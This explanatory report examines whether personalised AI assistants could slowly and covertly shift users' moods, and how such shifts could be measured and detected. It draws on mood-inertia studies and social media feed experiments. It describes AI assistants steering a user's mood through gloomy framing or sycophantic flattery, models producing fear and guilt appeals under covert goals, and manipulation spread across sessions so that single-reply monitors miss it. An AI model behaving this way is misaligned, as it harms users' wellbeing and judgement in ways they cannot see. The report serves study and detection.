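# Slow emotional manipulation by personalised AI and how it could be detected

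## What slow emotional manipulation means

In slow emotional manipulation, an AI system gradually changes someone's mood over many conversations, by means the person does not see. Each conversation contributes too little to notice. In an invented example, Ana talks most evenings to an assistant that keeps notes on their earlier conversations. She brings it ordinary worries about a curt message from her manager, a sore knee or money. For three months, the assistant answers slightly more gloomily than it otherwise would. It mentions the bad outcome first, or recalls last month's setback instead of the recovery. In another version, it flatters her by telling her a little too readily that she was right and the others were wrong. Each reply is polite, accurate enough and within the rules, and a friend reading along would not object to any of them.

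It is hard to know whether Ana's usual mood at the end of the three months is lower or higher than it would otherwise have been. The main difficulty is that nobody observes the replies the assistant did not give, or how Ana's three months would have gone if it had given them.

### Mood, manipulation and size

A mood is a diffuse good or bad feeling that lasts hours to days. An emotion is a brief reaction to one event. Paul Ekman Group's *Mood vs. Emotion*, which summarises the psychologist Paul Ekman's view, says that emotions last seconds to minutes and moods last hours, and that people find it harder to say what set off a mood. Non-specialists make a similar distinction. *Distinctions between emotion and mood* (Beedie, Terry and Lane, 2005) compared the answers of 106 people outside academia with 65 academic contributions. The academics most often cited duration (62%), followed by whether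 the feeling is about something (41%). The lay respondents most often cited cause (65%), followed by duration (40%). Ana's flash of anger at her manager's message is an emotion, and the flatness she feels all week is a mood. If she cannot say what caused the flatness, her own account is weak evidence about the assistant's role, whether or not she blames it.

In this report, manipulation means influence that works covertly or by exploiting a weakness, and so bypasses the person's own judgement. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups the competing accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and describes cases that each has trouble explaining. Nagging and guilt trips, for instance, look manipulative but are hardly hidden. Work on AI tends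 to treat concealment as central. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards a hidden objective, meaning a goal the system pursues without telling the user.

Slow emotional manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes as open about its aim and dependent on facts and reasons that hold up when the other person examines them. If the assistant laid out Ana's spending and argued that she could not afford the flat she wanted, her mood might well fall, but she could check the sums and disagree.

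Help can change someone's mood too. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that an assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. People also often give advice to change what others believe or do. So the direction of a shift does not show whether it is manipulation. Flattery can be manipulative even when it lifts Ana's mood, and honest bad news may lower her mood without being manipulative. For a related reason, Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that an attempt at manipulation does to a person's reasoning, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Outcome harm depends on whether the person changes for the worse.

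According to one version of the trickery account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an emotion is faulty if it does not suit the situation, like guilt over nothing. This test works less well for moods, because a mood is not about any one thing, and Ana may have real reasons to be gloomy.

Personalisation means adapting replies to information a system has stored or inferred about one user, often through memory of earlier conversations. Li and colleagues distinguish adapting within a conversation, retrieving stored information about the user, and changing the model itself. Ana's assistant needs only the stored information, which includes the setback it brings up. The same memory saves her from explaining her knee every evening, so personalisation can be used both to help and to manipulate.

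"Slightly" needs a unit. Researchers often ask people to rate valence, how positive or negative they feel, on a scale such as 0 to 100. Say Ana's evening ratings average 60 with a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation (SD) measures the usual spread of scores around their average. If her ratings follow the familiar bell curve, about two-thirds of her evenings fall within one SD, here between 45 and 75. Cohen's d expresses a difference between two averages in units of that spread:

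d = (average without the influence − average with it) / SD

If the gloomy replies lower her average to 57, d is 3/15, or 0.2. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rough labels, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Statistics How To gives Cohen's own example of a small effect, the difference in height between 15- and 16-year-old girls in the United States. For Ana, about 58 evenings in 100 would fall below her old average instead of 50, a change she would be unlikely to notice.

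Whether a small effect matters is a separate judgement. WISE's *Effect Sizes Review*, a university teaching page, points out that aspirin's effect on heart attacks is important although its d is below 0.10. By contrast, Lakens notes in *Effect Sizes* that a large enough study could reliably measure that 19-year-olds grow a centimetre in the next year, but they don't need to allow for this when buying clothes. The value of d also depends on which standard deviation (SD) is used. The SD can describe the spread of one person's days or of many people's averages. A three-point change gives a d of 0.2 with an SD of 15 but 0.3 with an SD of 10, so two studies can report different values of d for the same change in feeling.

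### Three claims

People who argue about slow manipulation often run three claims together:

- a system can produce a small shift in mood;
- the shift lasts or grows over months;
- someone could detect it.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, who either read static cards or talked with a model for at least five exchanges about public policy, finance or health. Both the cards and the model favoured one side. The model changed beliefs and choices more than the cards did in several comparisons, most clearly in finance and least in health. This is good evidence that a conversation can shift beliefs, though not that it can shift mood. It also doesn't show whether the change in beliefs lasted a week.

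An AI can produce an emotional effect that doesn't persist. If Ana's gloom wears off overnight, she will be no gloomier on the ninetieth evening than on the first. She may also get used to the AI's tone and stop responding to it.

Detection depends on who is looking. Ana has only her own memory, the company has records of every conversation, and an outside investigator may have neither. An average over very many people can reveal a shift that none of them would feel, which is how Facebook's experiment on its users' news feeds found its tiny effect. In one person, ordinary good and bad days can hide a shift of the same size.

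### Three possible sources

Suppose Ana's mood has in fact fallen. A company, or someone with access to the system's instructions, may have wanted this because they expect a low or flattered user to spend more or stay longer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that emotional manipulation is a design choice. It points to companion apps in which De Freitas and colleagues documented such manipulation, and to one app, Flourish, that lacked it. Flourish shows that a maker can avoid manipulation, but not that the makers who failed to avoid it intended to manipulate anyone.

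A model may use manipulative tactics even when its operator does not ask for them. In the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues analysed, manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only a covert goal and told not to deceive.

The shift may instead be a by-product of training. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of individual replies, which makes the kinds of reply people prefer more likely. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, argues that this favours replies that feel good immediately. The ratings reflect comfort and validation, but not whether the person copes better three months later. One familiar result is sycophancy, a system's tendency to affirm what the user says or believes whether or not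 that is warranted. This could give Ana the flattering assistant without anyone having planned it. The gloomy assistant is harder to explain this way, since few people rate gloomy replies highly. Training for engagement might produce it if worried users came back more often, but that is conjecture. Denton and colleagues also caution that training on such ratings is not the only driver of the long-term effects they describe.

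*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) states that a system will often have an incentive to change people if its reward depends on what they do and it can easily influence them. For example, a recommender system may earn more reward by making its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged. The paper treats incentives, intent, covertness and harm as separate dimensions, so a system could have an incentive to change people and do so covertly without anyone intending it. Philosophers dispute whether such influence counts as manipulation.

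The remaining possibility is chance. Moods change with work, illness, sleep and the season. Among a million users, many will have a bad three months whatever their assistant writes. An investigator who starts from the worst cases will find gloomy conversations in some of them, partly because unhappy people bring up unhappy subjects.

These sources leave different evidence. If a company assigned the gloomier replies to users at random, a large enough difference between the groups would rule out chance. It would not show whether an operator planned the effect or training produced it as a by-product, since both would lower the average in the same way. To tell these two apart, an investigator needs the system's instructions, the training objective, and records of what the company knew.

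### Why single replies do not settle it

Most safety testing examines individual replies or, at most, single conversations. In the Google-led paper *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that some risks exist only across a trajectory, the whole sequence of one user's conversations. In one of their examples, a user mentions depressive thoughts ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens within one conversation, but it may point to something more serious if it is spread over ten weekly conversations. A system that counts the mentions without tracking when they occur cannot tell the two cases apart.

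Their taxonomy lists ten long-term effects in four groups: socio-affective, cognitive, epistemic and clinical. The entry closest to Ana's case is "distributed persuasion / manipulation", which they describe as "persuasive pressure spread thinly across sessions, evading single-session detectors". This is more a possibility than a finding. The only study cited for it, by Akbulut and colleagues, tested single conversations and did not measure mood. The entry is in the epistemic group and concerns beliefs. The taxonomy covers mood elsewhere, under emotional dependence and mental-health problems.

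The arithmetic supports the claim about detectors. Suppose a reviewer scores every reply for gloominess, and Ana's assistant runs 0.2 SD gloomier than normal. A rule that flags 5 in 100 normal replies would flag about 7 in 100 of hers, and no single flagged reply would look different from a normal one. Now suppose the reviewer averages 300 replies. If the replies vary independently, chance would typically move that average by only about 0.06 SD, so a gap of 0.2 SD stands out. But the reviewer must know what the assistant would normally have written to someone with Ana's worries. Even then, the result concerns only the assistant's tone, and the reviewer would have to measure Ana's mood to learn whether it followed.

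In an October 2026 position paper, Li and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible reading of the disagreement. Over many conversations, though, the assistant keeps validating the same story and learns which explanations the user accepts. Li and colleagues coin the term "trajectory neglect" for people's habit of underestimating such harms because they focus on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents.

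They give three reasons why such harms are harder to see. First, a reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence leaves no single answer to inspect. Second, the cause is hard to establish because users arrive with their own troubles. If someone grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be turning to it because they are isolated, or both. Third, measuring these harms requires choices that a test of single outputs avoids, including which outcome to track, for how long and against what baseline. An average can hide a subgroup that is doing badly, while a careless search through subgroups can suggest harm where there is none.

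The difficulty of seeing a slow effect does not show that the effect is absent or that it causes harm. Li and colleagues call their example an illustration, not evidence that such a trajectory occurs in every system, and they require anyone alleging harm to name an adverse outcome and examine its relation to the use of AI. This matters because when a theory predicts that manipulation will be invisible, people can mistake the lack of visible manipulation for confirmation of the theory.

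### From neighbouring evidence to an assessment

The available research is mostly about related effects, such as the emotional tone of people's posts after a change to their feed, loneliness after some weeks with a chatbot, opinions after one persuasive exchange, and reactions to a tailored message. Mitchell and colleagues note that controlled trials of long-term chatbot use typically last weeks, and that field studies can run longer but cannot establish cause. Ana's case combines a small push, a personal memory and a hidden direction over three months, so any estimate of the effect's size has to rely on studies that share only some of these features.

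A sensible first step in finding out whether a system is slowly manipulating people's emotions, or in judging someone else's claim that it is, is to ask whether small daily pushes can add up at all, given how quickly moods recover. Experiments on feeds, chatbots, covert persuasion and personalised messages then suggest how large a shift to expect, which determines which measure of mood is sensitive enough and how many people an experiment needs. Monitoring inside the company and auditing from outside come next, because both depend on the size of the signal to look for. The last question is whether a confirmed shift amounts to manipulation, in ethics or in law, because a shift can be real without being manipulative.

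## Do small pushes on mood add up?

Ana's assistant can lower her mood a long way in small steps only if the effect of each step has not fully faded before the next. That depends largely on how fast ordinary moods fade, which psychologists have measured. Their measurements can be put into a short formula to predict how much the steps would add up.

### A simple model of daily mood

Take Ana's usual mood as zero, and measure each day's departure from it in SDs of her daily ratings. In the simplest model,

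today's departure = c × yesterday's departure + u + chance

The carry-over c is the share of yesterday's departure that remains today. The push u is what the assistant adds each day, and chance covers everything else, such as sleep, work and the sore knee. *To center or not to center?*, a methods paper on repeated ratings, uses the same equation without the push and treats a person's average as an equilibrium around which mood moves.

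Chance raises mood as often as it lowers it, so over many people it averages out and leaves the push. After one day the shift is u. On the second day a share c of that shift remains and a fresh push arrives, which makes u + cu. The third day's total is u + cu + c²u, and after n days

shift = u(1 + c + c² + … + cⁿ⁻¹) = u(1 − cⁿ)/(1 − c)

The second form comes from multiplying the sum by c and subtracting the result from the original, which cancels every term except u and ucⁿ. If c is less than 1, cⁿ shrinks towards zero as the days pass, and the shift levels off at u/(1 − c).

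Suppose the assistant pushes Ana's mood down by 0.02 SD a day for 90 days. With her SD of 15, that is 0.3 points a day on the 100-point scale. The size of this push is illustrative and doesn't come from a study.

| Carry-over c | Shift after 90 days | In Ana's points | Days to reach 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 SD | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 SD | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 SD | 0.6 | 4 |
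| 0.9 | 0.2 SD | 3 | 22 |
| 1 | 1.8 SD | 27 | no ceiling |

In the last row, Ana never recovers from anything, so the pushes add up and her average falls from 60 to 33. Expecting tiny daily pushes to produce a large effect means assuming a carry-over at or near 1. With a carry-over of 0.3, the assistant would have to push her down by 0.14 SD, about two points, every day to produce the three-point drop in the fourth row. Most of that drop would appear after the first conversation. Three days after the pushes stopped, less than 3% of it would remain, compared with 73% for a carry-over of 0.9.

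### How much of a mood lasts until tomorrow

Psychologists call this carry-over "emotional inertia". They estimate it by asking people to rate their feelings repeatedly, then calculating how well a person's deviation from their own average in one rating predicts their deviation in the next.

The day-to-day values are mostly low. *What's in a Day?* (De Haan-Rietdijk, Kuppens and Hamaker, 2016) analysed ratings from two groups of Leuven students who answered up to ten times a day, 95 of them for about one week and 79 for about two. The average carry-over from one day to the next was 0.10 in the first group and 0.18 in the second for negative feelings, and 0.25 and 0.28 for positive ones. *Daily emotional inertia and long-term subjective well-being among people living with HIV* (Rzeszutek, Gruszczyńska and Firląg-Burkacka, 2021) found higher values in a five-day diary kept by 131 people, 0.44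 for negative feelings and 0.38 for positive ones. *Trajectories of Suicidal Risk Impact Mood Regulation Differently in Patients* (2026) reports correlations of 0.29 and 0.39 between one day's mood and the next in two groups of people with bipolar disorder who were between episodes. With any carry-over from 0.10 to 0.44, the illustrative push would lower Ana's average by about half a point at most.

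Sleep removes much of a mood, though usually not all of it. Lücke, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *What happens at night?*, followed 254 adults in the Bronx with five prompts a day, for up to three two-week periods. The carry-over from the last evening rating to the first the next morning was about 0.19 for both negative and positive feelings. Between prompts 2.6 hours apart on the same day, it was 0.28 for negative feelings and 0.36 for positive ones. At the daytime rate of fading, less than 1% of a feeling would be left after the 13.7 hours between evening and morning, so feelings evidently fade more slowly at night. Seizer, Takano and Löchner (2026), in *Overnight negative emotion inertia is moderated by evening cortisol levels*, found no significant overnight carry-over on average, but they had only 26 participants, all women looking after a young child.

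Carry-over differs a good deal between people. Rzeszutek and colleagues found some participants with high carry-over and others with almost none. In the longer of the two Leuven studies, carry-over of positive feelings had a mean of 0.28 and an SD of 0.23 across people. If these values follow a bell curve, about 3 people in 100 are above 0.7 and fewer than 1 in 200 are above 0.9.

These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Using simulated data, de Haan-Rietdijk and colleagues showed that spillover from one hour to the next can be mistaken for carry-over between days. They also note that the usual way of centring the ratings biases the estimate downwards. Errors in the ratings also lower it, because a careless tap on the slider today does not persist until tomorrow. But even if the true value were 0.5, the illustrative push could produce only 0.04 SD.

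High carry-over also means that ordinary chance events can make a person's mood drift for weeks. Weigard, Loviska and Beltz (2021), in *Little evidence for sex or ovarian hormone influences on affective variability*, collected daily ratings from 142 people for 75 days. They plot one participant with high carry-over whose positive feelings declined for about fifteen days and then climbed until somewhere between day 50 and day 60. A similar decline in Ana's ratings would be weak evidence that anything was pushing her.

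### Whether the baseline can move

The model keeps Ana's usual mood fixed, and some research supports this. *Positive Affective Recovery in Daily Life as a Momentary Mechanism* compared psychiatric patients, people at risk of mental disorder and healthy controls after everyday stressors. Positive feelings dipped in all three groups but were back to their earlier level by the next assessment, once the researchers accounted for any further stressors in between. Over longer periods, people drift back towards a personal set-point after their circumstances change, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation or the hedonic treadmill. Rzeszutek and colleagues cite research in which positive and negative feelings remained remarkably stable many years after an HIV diagnosis. If a person's set-point survives such a diagnosis, gloomy wording should not easily change it.

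However, the diary studies cannot rule out a slow change in the set-point. They measure departures from each person's average over the same week or two, so they would not detect a shift in that average over three months. Suppose that nine-tenths of each push faded as usual, but one-tenth permanently shifted Ana's usual mood. After 90 days, those permanent shifts would add up to 0.18 SD, six times the maximum in the simple model with a carry-over of 0.3.

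For this to happen, the conversations would have to change something that lasts. Ana might come to believe that her colleagues dislike her, or stop calling a friend, and the belief or the lost friendship would then keep lowering her mood even if the conversations stopped. Rzeszutek and colleagues found a hint of a slower component of mood. Participants' average positive feelings during the five diary days predicted their life satisfaction six months later, even after allowing for their satisfaction at the start of the study, but their emotional inertia did not predict it. This correlation does not show what could change the slower component, but it suggests looking for accumulation in beliefs, habits and relationships, which an investigator would need to follow for months.

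### Pushes that fade, grow or meet a tipping point

A constant push is also an assumption. Suppose Ana gets used to the assistant's tone, so that each day's push is 5% weaker than the last. With a carry-over of 0.3, the shift peaks on the third day at just under 0.03 SD and is almost gone by day 90. With a carry-over of 0.9, it reaches about 0.1 SD in the second week and falls to 0.004 SD by day 90. An investigator who measured her mood only at the end would find no effect in either case. The trials that follow users for several weeks can test whether people do get used to chatbots.

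The push could instead grow if Ana came to trust the assistant more or talked to it for longer. There is some evidence that trust can grow. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, in which sycophantic replies increased users' trust in the system and their dependence on it. If growing trust tripled the daily push from 0.02 to 0.06 SD over the 90 days, then with a carry-over of 0.3 the shift would end just under 0.09 SD, three times the earlier figure. Almost all of it would come from the last few days' pushes.

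A tipping point would be more worrying. *Get Over It! A Multilevel Threshold Autoregressive Model for State-Dependent Affect Regulation* describes a version of the model in which carry-over depends on the person's current state. Ana's carry-over might be 0.3 on ordinary days and 0.9 once her mood falls below some level. A push of 0.02 SD would seldom take her below that level by itself. But if she was already close to it during a bad week at work, the push could be enough, and she would then take weeks to recover instead of days. Seizer and colleagues mention a related idea, critical slowing down, that people recover more and more slowly from upsets as they approach a breakdown. On this view, high inertia of negative feelings is a sign of vulnerability.

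The Bronx data give this only modest support. Lücke and colleagues found that negative feelings carried over more strongly when people had repetitive, unhelpful thoughts. A five-point rise in such thoughts on a ten-point scale went with an overnight carry-over about 0.09 higher, which would raise the average from 0.19 to 0.28, still far below 0.9. People with more symptoms of depression or anxiety did not differ significantly in carry-over. But the sample came from the general population, and a tipping point might exist only in people who are more severely ill.

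### Feedback between the user and the system

So far we have assumed that the assistant pushes equally hard whatever Ana's mood. A real assistant responds to what she writes, so if she arrives gloomier, its reply may be gloomier too. Suppose the reply adds back a share f of yesterday's departure from her usual mood. The carry-over then becomes c + f, and the ceiling rises to u/(1 − c − f). With c at 0.3 and f at 0.2, the ceiling goes from 0.03 to 0.04 SD. To reach 0.2 SD, f would have to be 0.6, and at 0.7 there would be no ceiling. A moderate amount of mirroring therefore matters little, but a system that added back most of a user's departure could turn small pushes into large shifts.

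Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested a similar loop, but participants judged other people's faces rather than their own moods. Fifty people saw sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent, so leaning towards the more common answer made its predictions more accurate.

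Another 50 people then did the task with this network over 300 trials. They gave their own answer first, saw the network's, and could change their mind. Their first answers showed what they had absorbed from earlier trials. At baseline they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network the figure averaged 56.3%, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. Participants who saw other people's answers showed no significant rise. When the researchers told another group that the network was a human, that group's bias still grew, but only to 55.3%.

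In a separate task, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. A biased algorithm shifted their estimates about as much as an accurate one improved them, but participants said the accurate one had influenced them more. People can evidently underestimate an influence that builds up through repetition, which affects how much weight to give Ana's own account.

The study is limited evidence that small pushes on mood add up. The 300 trials included no recovery period of days, and Glickman and Sharot say that further research must establish whether the bias lasts. They also did not retrain the network on the second group's answers, so the study covered only one turn of the loop. If the participants were learning to match the network, their bias would presumably have stopped growing near the network's 65%. A person can also see sadness in a stranger's face without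 feeling sad.

### The dispute over small effects

The claim that small effects matter because they accumulate is much older than chatbots. In 1985 the psychologist Robert Abelson illustrated it with baseball, where a batter's skill explains very little of the result of one turn at bat but matters a great deal over a season. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that a correlation of 0.05 (a d of about 0.1 for two groups of equal size) is "very small for the explanation of single events but potentially consequential" before very long. In 2022 Götz and colleagues went further and called small effects indispensable to psychology, partly because they can grow over time or across large populations.

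Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, accept that researchers should not dismiss an effect merely because it is small, but object that researchers now assume small effects accumulate without showing it. Of the 48 papers they examined that cite Götz and colleagues, 31 did so to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered an argument against its importance. An effect may be larger in daily life than in a study because repetition can enlarge it, or smaller because of habituation, resistance or a return to a set-point. Anyone who relies on repetition should therefore explain, in testable terms, why the opposing mechanisms are absent or weaker. Anvari and colleagues ask the same of anyone who calls an effect unimportant.

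Their objection is especially strong for mood. A hit in April still counts in September because the season's total never falls, whereas a low mood in April has usually lifted by May. Abelson's argument applies best to outcomes that don't fade, such as money spent or friendships ended. Some consequences of mood may also last. *Daily Stressor-Related Negative Mood and its Associations with Flourishing and Daily Curiosity* cites research suggesting that the effects of daily stressors on mental and physical health can accumulate, which could happen even if mood itself recovered every time.

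### One person and a million people

Small effects can also add up across many people, which is different from building up in one person over time. Anvari and colleagues give the example of mass media campaigns against smoking, whose effects are small by Cohen's labels but important because so many people quit.

Suppose an assistant lowers the mood of a million users by 0.03 SD, and their moods follow a bell curve. On a given day, the number who are more than two SDs below their usual mood would rise from about 22,800 to about 24,400. A public health official could reasonably care about this increase, and a company could cause it without any user's mood sinking further from week to week. But it would not be evidence that the mood of Ana, or any other particular user, had fallen a lot over three months.

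An average drop in mood of 0.03 SD could mean that everyone feels very slightly worse. It could also mean that mood has dropped by a full SD in 3 users out of 100, perhaps because their moods recover unusually slowly, and has not changed in the other 97.

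## How much social media feeds shift mood

The daily push of 0.02 SD in the last section was only an illustration. The closest measurements come from experiments on social media feeds, in which companies and researchers changed what some users saw and compared them with users whose feeds stayed the same. In several of these experiments the participants, like Ana, did not know what had changed. The experiments lasted from one week to about six months.

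### The Facebook experiment of 2012

In an experiment covering 689,003 people, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts in the News Feeds of randomly chosen users for one week in January 2012. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) used the results to test for emotional contagion, the spread of feelings from one person or text to another person.

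Software counted a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and used a list of negative words to identify negative posts in the same way. By this rule, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative. Facebook left positive posts out of one group's feeds and negative posts out of another's, each with a probability between 10% and 90% that depended on the user's ID. An omitted post could appear the next time the user viewed the feed, and it always stayed on the page of the friend who wrote it. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a matching share of posts regardless of their emotional content. This separated the effect of losing positive or negative posts from the effect of having fewer posts to read.

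The outcome was the users' own writing. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week, and the researchers calculated what percentage of each person's words were positive or negative. Compared with the controls, the differences in percentage points were:

| Posts hidden | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 (d = 0.02) | +0.04 (d = 0.001 as printed) |
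| Negative | +0.06 (d = 0.008) | −0.07 (d = 0.02) |

The printed d of 0.001 looks like a mistake. For two groups of equal size, d is roughly 2t/√n, where n is the number of people. Here t is the difference divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference. With t = 2.71 and n of about 310,000, d is 0.01. The same formula reproduces the other three values, so the real range is about 0.008 to 0.02.

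Users wrote just under 200 words each that week on average. A fall of 0.1 percentage points is one fewer positive word per thousand, or about one fewer for every five users over the week.

Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' posts influence people's moods. Hiding posts that expressed one emotion also changed how much users expressed the opposite emotion, which copying words would not explain. The posts weren't addressed to the user, who saw no faces and heard no voices, so text alone is evidently enough for emotions to spread. The results also contradicted the worry that other people's happiness makes us miserable by comparison, since users wrote less happily when they saw fewer happy posts. Hiding good posts and hiding bad posts had effects of similar size. If people had been reacting to the news itself rather than to their friends' feelings, they should have reacted more strongly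 to bad news.

Inferring moods from words is the weakest part of this argument, even setting aside how well emotion words track feelings. Without any change in mood, someone who sees fewer holiday photos has fewer holidays to write about, and may adjust their tone to what seems normal on the site. The effect on the opposite emotion is the best reply to this objection, but it is also the least certain result. For the rise in positive words, t was only 2.19, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3 times in 100.

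On the other hand, d may understate the effect on feelings. A d of 0.02 for a change of 0.1 percentage points implies an SD of about 5 points, around an average of about 5% positive words per person. Much of that spread must be noise, because a single "great" makes up 5% of a twenty-word post. A steadier measure of the same feelings would have a smaller SD and therefore give a larger d.

Estimating a three-month effect from a one-week experiment requires assuming a carry-over, the share of one day's mood shift that remains the next day. If hiding posts had the same direct effect on mood every day, the total shift would rise towards a ceiling. With a carry-over of 0.3, the week's average would already be 94% of that ceiling, and a longer experiment would have found almost the same effect. With a carry-over of 0.9, the average would be about a third of the ceiling, so a d of 0.02 could grow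 to 0.06. Kramer and colleagues pooled the whole week, so their result doesn't show whether the effect was growing or fading by the last day, or whether it outlasted the experiment.

The paper caused an outcry. Critics objected that participants had agreed only to Facebook's terms of service and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics, according to *Emotional Contagion*, part of the digital research textbook *Bit by Bit*. Cornell University had decided that the study fell outside its review programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the US federal policy on research consent. But he was concerned that its practices may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting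 participants opt out.

The dispute may have helped create an ethics review process at Facebook. *Bit by Bit* cites some commentators who say that companies kept running such experiments but stopped talking about them in public. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, a commentary in *Science*, points out that outside researchers generally need the platform's collaboration to run such experiments and rarely get it. The later experiments described below all rely on volunteers.

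### Rain in another city

Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, looked for contagion on Facebook without changing anyone's feed. People choose friends who resemble them, and friends influence each other in both directions, so a gloomy person having gloomy friends is not evidence of contagion. To get around this, the researchers used rain, which changes what people in one city post but is not caused by their feelings. Economists call such an outside cause an instrumental variable.

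Coviello and colleagues studied posts by English-speaking users in the 100 largest US cities over 1,180 days between 2009 and 2012. They first estimated how rain affected users' own posts. An average rainy day cut the number of positive posts by 1.19% and raised the number of negative ones by 1.16%. They then estimated how much these changes affected posts by friends in cities that were dry that day. Each extra positive post led to 1.75 extra positive posts among the writer's friends, and each extra negative post led to 1.29 extra negative ones. They estimated that a rainy day in New York produces about 1,500 additional negative posts there and about 700 by friends elsewhere.

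Two checks support the method. Future rain did not predict friends' posts today, though it might have if some hidden factor linked the cities. The estimates also changed little after the researchers allowed for posts about the weather, so friends were not simply talking about the rain too.

The figures of 1.75 and 1.29 are totals over all of a person's friends, so for someone with 200 friends they amount to less than 0.01 extra posts from each. The totals are also hard to take literally, because if each positive post led to 1.75 others, and each of those to 1.75 more, the number of posts would grow without end. The study is better evidence that emotional expression spreads than of how strongly it spreads.

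These results are numbers of posts, so they do not convert directly into SDs, but they can be roughly compared with the 2012 experiment. In that experiment, hiding positive posts for a week lowered users' share of positive words by about 2% of its usual level, perhaps twice the effect of a rainy day on the number of positive posts. The two studies are not fully independent, since they used the same kind of word list and Kramer was an author of both, but their weaknesses differ. Nobody hid posts in the rainfall study, so the side effects of tampering with a feed cannot explain its results.

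### Asking people how they feel

Later experiments asked users directly how they felt. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest, which academics ran with Meta before the US election of November 2020. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks off the platform among people who had all agreed to deactivate.

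Afterwards, participants rated how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. On an index combining the three answers, leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 SD and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. On average, these effects are equivalent to about 4 in 100 people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The control groups' emotional state dipped by slightly more than this around the election, by 0.07 to 0.09 SD. Psychological interventions such as mindfulness training improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average.

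Effects varied around the average. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram led to an improvement of 0.111 SD, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Seven earlier experiments, in which people gave up social media for at least a week, found an average improvement of 0.11 SD. Their estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, and the highest came from a study of only 140 people.

The 0.06 SD effect comes from people leaving a platform, and the effect of a manipulated feed may differ. The participants knew they had left, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the people Meta invited completed the study. Participants also spent most of the time they saved on other apps (all of it, in the Instagram group), so the experiment largely compares one app with another. Leaving a platform also removes both its pleasures and its irritations, so a feed that someone had tilted in one direction could in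 principle shift mood more than the whole site does on balance.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that changed how much hostile political content people saw on X. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 users whose feeds contained at least some politics. A browser extension passed each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight hostile features, such as dislike of the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with four or more. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added them for others for seven days. Control groups saw their normal feeds.

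Participants occasionally rated their feelings from 0 to 100 on a slider in the feed, placed where a flagged post had been or would have been. Anger fell by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7 when the feed showed fewer hostile posts, and they rose by 5.1 and 4.4 when it showed more. Calm and excitement did not change significantly. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, these shifts are about 0.2 to 0.3 SD after adjusting for each person's earlier ratings, and somewhat less relative to the full spread of ratings. The public data for the final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), include the in-feed ratings, so anyone can calculate the SDs exactly.

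These effects are far larger than those in the other experiments, apparently mainly because of when participants were asked about their emotions. They answered right after the point in the feed where they had or had not seen a hostile post, so the slider measured their reaction to what they had just read. In a survey the day after the experiment, they reported how often they had felt each emotion on social media during the past week, and the groups did not differ significantly. Piccardi and colleagues infer that the effects were probably short-lived. That fits the evidence on how fast feelings fade, but the survey was an imprecise check. For anger in the group that saw fewer hostile posts, its results are compatible with anything from no change to a fall of about 0.3 SD.

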